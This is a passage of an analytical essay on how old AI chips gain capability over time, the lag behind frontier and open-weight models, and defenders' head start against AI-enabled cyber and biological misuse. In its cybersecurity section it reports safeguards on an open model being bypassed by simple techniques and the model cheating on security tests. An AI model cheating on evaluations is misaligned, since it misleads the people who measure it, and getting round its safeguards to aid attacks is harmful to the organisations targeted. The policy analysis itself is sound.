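The paper may also understate how much the gains depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Tillman cites later work that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP in one case and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP in another, with the gain still growing in both.

The bigger problem with applying this work to old chips is that Gundlach and colleagues ran no tests of their own on data and did not study post-training at all, though most recent progress may have come from those two areas. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. Better data might also help small runs more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room to learn only part of what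 is in its data, while a large one can learn almost all of it.

AI companies could settle much of this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the companies compare their methods every few months. Their training runs don't grow much in that time, so scale dependence would barely inflate the results. Davidson wants the companies to publish these figures. The figures would also be a much better guide to what a large fixed cluster can gain than comparisons with a 2012 LSTM.

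### When old chips could match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of December 2026. The owner of the 10,000 A100s, who can manage 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, needs to be about 46 times as efficient to match it. With chips failing at 5% a year, the wait is

t = ln 46 / (a − 0.05).

| Algorithmic progress | Basis | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
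| 1.5-fold a year | 155-fold gain over 2012–2025 | 11 years | about 2038 |
| 1.57-fold a year | Patel and Han's small-scale experiments | 9.6 years | mid-2036 |
| 1.9-fold a year | Tillman's 13-month doubling | 6.5 years | mid-2033 |
| 3-fold a year | Approximate result of the 2024 equation | 3.7 years | mid-2030 |
| 10-fold a year | Ho's best guess | 1.7 years | mid-2028 |
| 50-fold a year | Top of Ho's 80% interval | 1 year | end of 2027 |

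The dates show when the owner could start the run. An owner willing to run the chips for a full year would need only a 13-fold gain, which would shorten the wait from 3.7 years to 2.4 at threefold progress a year.

Chip failures lengthen the wait only slightly at the faster rates, but more at the slower ones. Without failures, the wait would be two months shorter at threefold a year and six months shorter at 1.9-fold a year.

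Matching Grok 4 itself would take less time, because xAI used 2025 training methods and those have since improved. If progress really is tenfold a year, the example cluster could do it within months.

If the owner has access to the best methods, a wait of two to seven years seems a more defensible forecast than any single row. The two slowest rates come from experiments or extrapolations at scales millions of times smaller than this cluster's, and they leave out most of post-training, so they are probably too low for methods as a whole. The fastest rates depend heavily on distillation, a few pairs of models, and benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to do well on.

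### Whether the best methods reach old chips

The same chips can do more each year only if their holder gets access to better methods, which may not happen. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, along with the data they pay experts to write. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Scale alone explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but proprietary techniques and algorithmic advances mattered considerably away from it. The holder of a fixed stock of chips is by definition away from the frontier, so secrecy could greatly limit what that holder can do with them.

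How much secrecy slows the holder depends on whether the methods leak. If every method leaks after a year, through publications, departing employees or theft, the holder progresses at the same rate as everyone else but a year behind. At threefold a year, the wait in the table grows from 3.7 years to about 4.7. If the most important methods never leak, the holder's rate of progress, a, is lower and the delay keeps growing. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold a year is a rough guide to this second case because they used only public recipes and data, though small runs probably understate what public methods can do on a large cluster.

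Holders can also discover methods themselves. Tillman argues that scale-dependent methods become obvious once someone has enough compute to test them, since even a bad implementation of the Transformer would easily beat an LSTM in a large run today. On this view, 10,000 A100s are enough to rediscover much of what frontier developers found at 10^25 FLOP. But the experiments would run on the same chips as the training run, so an owner who uses half the chips' time for experiments has half as much compute left for training. At threefold progress a year, that adds about eight months to the wait.

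### New number formats and memory

Some of the progress depends on features that old chips lack. Developers increasingly train and run models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. The H100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and the B200 has them for 4-bit. The A100 has neither, though it can multiply 8-bit integers, which are more useful for inference than for training. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 when both use 16 bits, but only about a sixth as fast when the H100 uses 8 bits.

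This widens the gap between old and new chips without making the old ones slower. A method designed for 8-bit numbers will generally also work with 16-bit ones. New formats therefore matter more to the relative argument than to the absolute one. For the absolute argument, the main danger is double counting. Estimates of *a* that count FLOP leave out the benefit of lower-precision formats, but estimates based on cost may include it, and the owner of A100s won't get that benefit.

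In one of Byrnes's examples, training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now match it for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes roughly divides this into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations for a particular setup and eightfold from better data. Someone still using 2019 hardware would get at most the last three, a combined 100-fold saving, or 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The gain from optimisations is also limited, because utilisation can't go above 100%.

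Memory limits small holders of chips more than large ones. Training with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, or 200 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cluster of 10,000 A100s has more than enough memory, although its chips may spend more time exchanging data and fall below 40% utilisation. Running the same model at 8 bits per parameter takes a terabyte, more than the 640 gigabytes in a typical server with eight A100s. At 4 bits the model fits, because an A100 can store the parameters in compressed form and expand them before multiplying. This reduces accuracy somewhat, and the A100 doesn't get the speedup that a B200 would get from 4-bit numbers.

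Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, puts old chips at a greater disadvantage. A model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the computation is therefore inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If reinforcement learning supplies a growing share of algorithmic progress, A100s will gain less from it than their FLOP count suggests, and the waits in the table will be too short.

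## From a gap in compute to a gap in capability

The relative and absolute arguments describe the same chips, so one model should cover both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) nearly provides one. Its model was designed for developers with money to spend, so it needs one change to fit someone who can only keep running old chips.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

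In the model, a developer spends i dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how much computation the money buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine how well the resulting model performs, p = f_a(b). Performance means something researchers can measure directly, such as loss. A capability is what the model can do in the real world, and it may appear quite suddenly as performance improves. Together, the two steps give

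p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve each year. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this progress. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, for rich and poor developers alike.

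For the owner of a fixed stock, f_h drops out and the model becomes p = f_a(b·exp(−δt)), where b is what the chips could do at the start. In the ImageNet case, better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, which is a reduction of about 40-fold in four years. Price performance doubled roughly every two years, which gives another factor of four. The product, 160-fold, is close to the 200-fold fall in cost. Someone still using 2017 chips would have gained only the 40-fold reduction from algorithms.

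Suppose that any model above a certain level of performance has some "capability X". The largest investors reach X first. A few years later, medium-sized companies can train a model with X, and eventually individuals can too. By then the largest investors have more capable models. The spread of X is consistent with the absolute argument, and the leaders' continued advantage is consistent with the relative one.

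This version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions.

Leaders' spending has grown greatly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Higher spending lets the leaders reach X sooner and widens their advantage, but it doesn't change when old chips reach X unless it also speeds up algorithmic progress.

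Unequal access to better methods does delay that date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how efficiently different companies turn training compute into scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. Beyond these shared gains, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficient. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. How soon old chips are enough to reach a modest capability therefore depends heavily on whose methods their owner can use.

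Dropping the last assumption has the largest effect. A holder who can download or steal a model with capability X doesn't have to train one, and needs only enough chips to run it.

### How fast the lag grows

A ratio between two amounts of compute says little about capability, but it is easy to convert into time. The lag is how long ago the frontier had what the old chips can reach now. Let g be the growth rate of frontier training compute, a the rate of algorithmic progress and δ the rate at which chips fail. If both sides have the same algorithms, the frontier's effective compute is F·exp((g + a)t) and the old chips' is C·exp((a − δ)t). The lag L is how far back in time the frontier's effective compute equals what the old chips have today:

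F·exp((g + a)(t − L)) = C·exp((a − δ)t).

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L(t) = [ln(F/C) + (g + δ)t] / (g + a).

The lag therefore grows by (g + δ)/(g + a) years per year. In that year, the old chips advance by (a − δ)/(g + a) years' worth of frontier progress. The fractions add up to one, which is why the relative and absolute arguments don't contradict each other. As long as algorithms improve faster than chips fail, the stock becomes more capable while falling further behind the frontier.

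If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve threefold and 5% of the chips are lost, the lag grows by about seven months a year and the stock advances by about five. Epoch AI's current figure for compute growth is fivefold a year. At that rate, the lag grows by 7.4 months a year and the stock advances by 4.6.

These figures hold only if old chips gain as much from new algorithms as the frontier does. If they gain more slowly, at a rate a′, the lag grows by 1 − (a′ − δ)/(g + a) years per year. If a′ matches the 13-month doubling discussed earlier (1.9-fold a year), the lag grows by about nine months a year instead of seven.

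| Frontier compute growth | Frontier algorithmic progress | Progress on old chips | Lag grows each year by | Old chips advance each year by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 6.9 months | 5.1 months |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.9-fold | 9.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.9-fold | 9.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 5.1 months | 6.9 months |
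| 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 5.9 months | 6.1 months |

Faster algorithmic progress slows the growth of the lag because the frontier's extra chips then account for less of its progress. At the 60-fold rate that MIRI found for catching up, the lag would grow only 3.5 months a year. But while both sides had the same algorithms, the lag would shrink only if the frontier's training compute fell faster than old chips failed. If developers stopped increasing their training compute, chip failures would still add about 17 days a year to the lag at threefold algorithmic progress.

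In the earlier example, the frontier run of December 2026 had about 46 times the compute of the 10,000 A100s, which amounts to a lag of 17 months at current growth rates. By December 2029 the frontier run has about 6,700 times as much, but the lag is only 39 months, so the owner of the A100s could train a model about as good as the frontier model of September 2026. A government looking only at the compute ratio would see the cluster become negligible, although the lag has little more than doubled.

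The lag is also longer by ln k/(g + a) years if the owner's methods are k times less efficient than the frontier's. By the estimates of Mertens and colleagues, lacking DeepSeek's advantage would add about four months to the lag, and lacking Microsoft's would add about 18.

The table's last row shows what happens if frontier compute eventually grows only as fast as the world's stock of chips. Part of that slowdown may come soon. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which making them longer would no longer make economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, frontier compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the lag would grow by 6.7 months a year.

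### Diminishing returns and performance ceilings

A longer lag doesn't always mean a larger gap in capability, because the frontier may gain little from its extra compute. One well-known set of experiments found that the exponent α in the loss curve is 0.155. If that is right, halving a model's distance from the floor (the lowest possible loss) takes about 90 times as much compute. A frontier model with 46 times the compute of the A100s would be a little over half as far from the floor as a model trained on the A100s.

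Some tasks also have a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Ceilings can be practical as well as technical. For example, a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise a fixed set of commands gets no better when its model learns rare words. Once the leaders are near a ceiling, they gain little from further progress, while everyone else continues to catch up.

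Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, developed this into a general argument that AI capabilities will converge. They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Hardware gets 1.4 times better per dollar each year and algorithms 2.8 times better, for both. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, both start with 10^20 FLOP, and the gap between their losses is

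1070·[(3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)].

The gap in loss starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage in loss is smaller than it was in year three.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, *Meek Models* puts it at about ten years. The count starts when the meek budget was last enough for a frontier model, which for $1,000 was around 2017.

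Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson then converted loss into MMLU scores and found the same pattern. The scores differ little at first, then a lot, and then converge. If a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They found some support for this convergence in prices, as the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models at any price. But that comparison is about running models. For training, which matters more for the theory, they had to use parameter count as a stand-in for compute, and the gap appeared to be constant or even growing.

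The owner of a fixed stock of chips converges on the frontier more slowly than the meek developer, who can buy better chips every year. At fivefold compute growth and threefold algorithmic progress, the gap in loss between a model trained on the 10,000 A100s and the frontier would grow for another 17 months and then shrink. Ten years from now, it would still be almost 40% of its peak. If the exponent is 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues later measured for a modern Transformer, the peak is nearly four years away. Many of the chips may fail before the gap narrows much.

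### Whether the gap really closes

That later work on scale dependence also undermines the original calculation. *Meek Models* assumes that a $1,000 training run benefits from the full 2.8-fold annual algorithmic progress, but small runs may gain much less. If the meek developer's algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the gap peaks at 0.37 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it is about 0.26, almost three times as large as in the original calculation.

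A small gap in loss may also matter more than it appears to. *Meek Models* gives a formula for how many tokens of text an ideal observer needs, on average, to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. The observer would need 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 30 after ten years, which is only a couple of sentences. By year twenty, the observer would need more than 200 tokens, or about one long paragraph.

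The most important reply comes partly from the same people. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose authors include all three from *Meek Models*, show that convergence depends on what one measures. They call a measure P meek if, for any growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t grows.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, assuming its growth is reasonably regular. The boundary is log log C because log(b^t·C₀) and log(a^t·C₀) both grow in proportion to t, where a and b are now yearly multiples of effective compute, not the rates used above. Their ratio therefore approaches log b/log a, and taking logarithms again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference. Very few measures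 that people care about grow that slowly.

But the same ability often has both kinds of measure. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps.

| | Failure rate per step | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips, at the start | 1% | 69 steps |
| Frontier, at the start | 0.1% | 693 steps |
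| Old chips, later | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| Frontier, later | 0.001% | 69,300 steps |

In this example, the gap in failure rates shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, while the gap in task length grows from about 600 steps to almost 69,000. The old chips would catch up on jobs of 500 steps but fall far behind on projects lasting months.

Chess works the same way. A cheap phone can now beat any human, so small computers have caught up when measured by win rates against people. But the strongest engine can keep improving against other engines, at least for a long time. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a winner-takes-all contest, the frontier model may win even when its advantage is tiny. Convergence doesn't help the weaker side in such a contest, because it has to be better than its opponent to win.

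If most of the harm from a dangerous capability becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, limits on compute only delay that harm. But the number of targets an attacker can reach, or how quickly it can exploit a weakness, may keep increasing as models become more capable.

The proof of convergence also requires the weaker side's effective compute to keep growing. If its stock of chips is fixed, that growth can come only from better algorithms. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where better algorithms eventually stop helping small runs, the gap would never close, even on a measure with an upper limit.

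Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are also unsure whether their argument in *Meek Models* holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The paper's loss curve describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, where there is only so much to learn, but these methods let developers keep changing what a model learns.

### What open-weight models change

Everything so far assumes that the owner of old chips trains a model from scratch. If the owner downloads an open-weight model instead, the quality available depends on how far open models are behind closed ones.

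In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open and closed models using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open release, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, when it was the best open model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then drops.

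Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a range from 2.2 to 9.8 months over the years. The lag also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. All of these measurements understate the distance to the true frontier, since companies have stronger models they haven't released.

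Even a ten-month lag is much shorter than the 17 months for the A100 cluster, and it shows no sign of growing by seven months a year. Open developers keep buying chips, so the formula for a fixed stock doesn't apply to them. As long as they keep publishing their models, the quality of the models that old chips can run will advance by about 12 months of progress a year instead of five.

The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose six points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, but the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024. A four-month lag is therefore a gap of two points at the old rate and almost five at the new one.

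Developers could also stop releasing open models. Suppose the last one came out today, three months behind the frontier. At the rates above, it would be about three years before the owner of the A100s could train a better model from scratch, though improving the downloaded model would probably be quicker.

Training a good open model doesn't necessarily take a huge cluster, either. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which took roughly 86 times as much compute half a year earlier. The 10,000 A100s could do Kimi K2.5's training computation in 53 days. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the count for Kimi K2.5 leaves out any help from larger models' outputs, but the comparison suggests that an owner of these chips with the right methods and data could already match Grok 4.

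### Quality and quantity

Open weights give the owner of old chips a model's quality, meaning how hard a task one copy can do. The quantity, meaning how many copies the owner can run and how fast, still depends on the chips.

The best open models need several servers to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026), so it takes up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. That fits on five servers with eight A100s each, leaving a little memory for processing requests. The 10,000 A100s could hold 250 copies, each of which can handle many requests at once. Kimi K2, the one-trillion-parameter model from a year earlier, fits on two servers, so the same chips could hold 625 copies. An owner who always moves to the newest model may therefore be able to run fewer copies.

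An owner who needs only a fixed level of quality can run more copies of a model on the same chips over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms alone accounting for about a threefold fall. Old chips benefit only from the better algorithms. At that rate, even if 5% of the chips fail each year, the remaining chips can do 23 times the original work after three years.

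A rival with new chips gains from the same algorithms and also adds hardware. Suppose both sides always have the same open model, and the rival starts out able to run ten copies for every one that the owner of old chips can run. If the rival's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock of chips, it can run about 200 copies for every one after three years. If its capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, like the world's capacity to run AI agents, it can run over 1,100.

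Each copy of a model also runs more slowly on old chips, since an A100 reads from memory about a quarter as fast as a B200. Splitting the model across more A100s gives a limited speedup, because the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data.

Running more copies of a model helps a lot when a job divides into thousands of separate pieces, such as checking many programs for the same flaw. It helps less with a single hard problem. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, but Fogelson and colleagues report that the returns eventually diminish, and that so far they have diminished sharply for long tasks. A large stock of old chips running a weak model therefore can't always match a better model. Someone with a few servers and a good open model may already have enough compute for a task that needs doing only once.

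## Catastrophic misuse and the head start of defenders

Catastrophic misuse means using AI to help cause harm on a very large scale, such as shutting down a power grid or releasing an engineered virus. The absolute measure fits this case. If a harm requires only a fixed level of capability, a holder of old chips who has reached that level can still cause the harm when others have better models. The same chips can do more each year, so their holder can cause more kinds of harm over time.

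The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a version of this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid, and argues that the second kind gets harder to enforce every year. She compares this to nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Real bombs still need enriched uranium, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that this physical bottleneck makes nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable.

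Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers, who would have stronger models first, could use this lead for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. On this view, the danger depends on how far ahead the defenders are, which is a relative measure.

### When a head start is long enough

Both arguments fit into one condition. Let H be the head start, meaning the time between the date defenders get a capability and the date holders of old chips get it. Let W be any useful warning that defenders have before the first date, and T the time they need to put defences in place. The head start protects people only if

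H + W ≥ T.

If defenders are slow to notice the danger or act on it, W is negative. The defences also have to keep working afterwards, since the attackers' models will continue to improve.

Chip counts can help to estimate H, but not T. A two-year head start is ample for a flaw that engineers can fix in two weeks, but too short if the only defence takes five years to build.

For someone who has to train a model on old chips, H is long. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, the 10,000 A100s from the earlier example would need about 3.7 years to match a frontier run of December 2026. They would need even longer for capabilities that the frontier reaches later. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year and 5% of the chips failing, each year that passes before a capability first appears adds

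(g + δ)/(a − δ) = 1.66/1.05 ≈ 1.6 years

to the wait. A capability that first appeared in December 2027 would therefore reach the cluster about 5.2 years later. This is a real point in favour of the relative argument: the growing distance between old chips and the frontier gives defenders more time to deal with each new danger. It doesn't postpone the dangers that the frontier has already created.

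Downloading an open-weight model could cut the wait from 3.7 years to a few months, and a thief who stole a closed model's parameters might not have to wait at all.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its spread. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the release of open models, which increases H, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, which increases W.

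Many of the preparations Toner has in mind don't involve AI. They include training staff at water and power companies, planning for recovery from attacks, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, from 2024, had already urged governments to put more effort into adaptation alongside attempts to control what models can do.

Chip controls have a small place in this strategy. Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many groups can build the largest clusters. By this reasoning, tracking chips might delay a hostile group that wanted to train its own frontier model, but would do little to keep attackers from using a published model.

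Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, or several new dangers may arrive within a few years. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes an already published model much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because nobody can recall the copies.

Another objection is that the frontier is what matters, since defenders can always use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner accepts that this will sometimes work but treats it as one part of adaptation. This advantage is a weak reason to rely on the gap alone. A better model can write a patch, but the owner of a 15-year-old control system still has to install it, which may mean stopping the machinery.

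Some of the disagreement may also be about wording. Toner has found that many people who speak of nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to Toner's own position. Deliberate delays have so far been much shorter. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced a delay of two weeks, about the time it takes to patch one serious flaw. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the parameters of GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its safeguards.

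### How offence and defence scale

If attackers and defenders both get more capable, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, treat the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of what the attacker invests, A, and what the defender invests, D. Their main measure of the balance is

D / (the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success).

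A higher value means attacking is easier. Earlier writers often treated this ratio as constant, so that if $3 million spent on attack offsets $1 million spent on defence, $6 million must offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

Their example is a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a full wall is much more than twice as useful. They find the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. Extra investment first helps the attacker, who can concentrate on the gaps, and later helps the defender, who begins to run out of gaps to close. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

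A toy calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender hasn't fixed. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can use 100·p(1 − p) flaws. If the defender fixes only a fraction f of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use 100·p(1 − f·p).

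| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 14% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 79 |
| 100% | 0 | 86 |

The 14% comes from an early count in Anthropic's programme for defenders, cited in Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, when developers had patched 75 of 530 reported issues. Many of those reports were probably recent, so 14% is too pessimistic as a long-run figure. But in this model, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker when f is below one half, so a shift towards defence depends on repairs.

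The benefit of a head start also depends on the defender's investment keeping up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. A small hospital may stay at the low levels of investment, where extra investment favours attackers, long after a browser company has reached the high levels, where it favours defenders.

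Some other features of cyberattacks have little to do with scale, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several that favour each side. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders have to keep their systems reliable and have more bureaucracy. But attacks take time, defenders outnumber attackers, and an attacker may have to get through several layers of defence.

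OD-scaling isn't universal either. Garfinkel and Dafoe think its conditions may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Even if it holds for software, it may not hold for biology.

### The head start in cybersecurity

The best evidence on H comes from cybersecurity, because several groups have tested open and closed models on the same tasks. The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those for technically minded beginners to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

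AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare with one another than of their chances against a well-guarded company.

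Epoch AI reached a similar figure for the next model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The delay was shorter for one important ability, building exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for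 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A single score can mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating on some of its tests, though the model also succeeded at multistage attacks. A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. The open-weight model Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on a general index when its parameters came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US–UK test from July in which Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

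Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Futurum, a typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch. A head start of five months is about ten times as long, which leaves ample time to patch a single flaw in well-maintained software. But thousands of reports at once create a backlog, and users are protected only after they install the patches.

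Publishing a security fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before the update reaches users. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest exploit took 12 hours.

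For flaws like these, the months by which open models trail closed ones don't matter, because the attacker can start from the public fix. The defender's head start is the day or two that the attacker needs to turn that fix into an attack. Firefox now ships updates every week, so T can exceed H even for a product with a good security team.

The experiment has limits. It cost over $100,000 to set up and test, and the latest attacks also needed a separate unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after roughly another $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. They propose ways to reduce T, such as keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

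*Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favour defenders, because human labour has always limited the search and models can make it much more thorough. It also predicts a difficult 2026 and 2027, because patches reach users slowly. This seems right for software and is consistent with OD-scaling, but it is less reassuring for organisations that run old equipment or have no security staff. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an admission that they can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

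Defenders' next head start has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security controls than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never broke into it. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, anyone with a few servers could have a model with comparable hacking ability by around the middle of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun offering vetted defenders GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model that finds flaws and develops fixes. A software company can probably make good use of those months, but a water utility that has to replace its control systems probably can't.

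### The head start in biology

Defenders have less they can measure in biology, and more they need to build. The main worry is that a model could help someone without expert training make a known pathogen. Developers have set capability thresholds for this. Anthropic's covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological and similar weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

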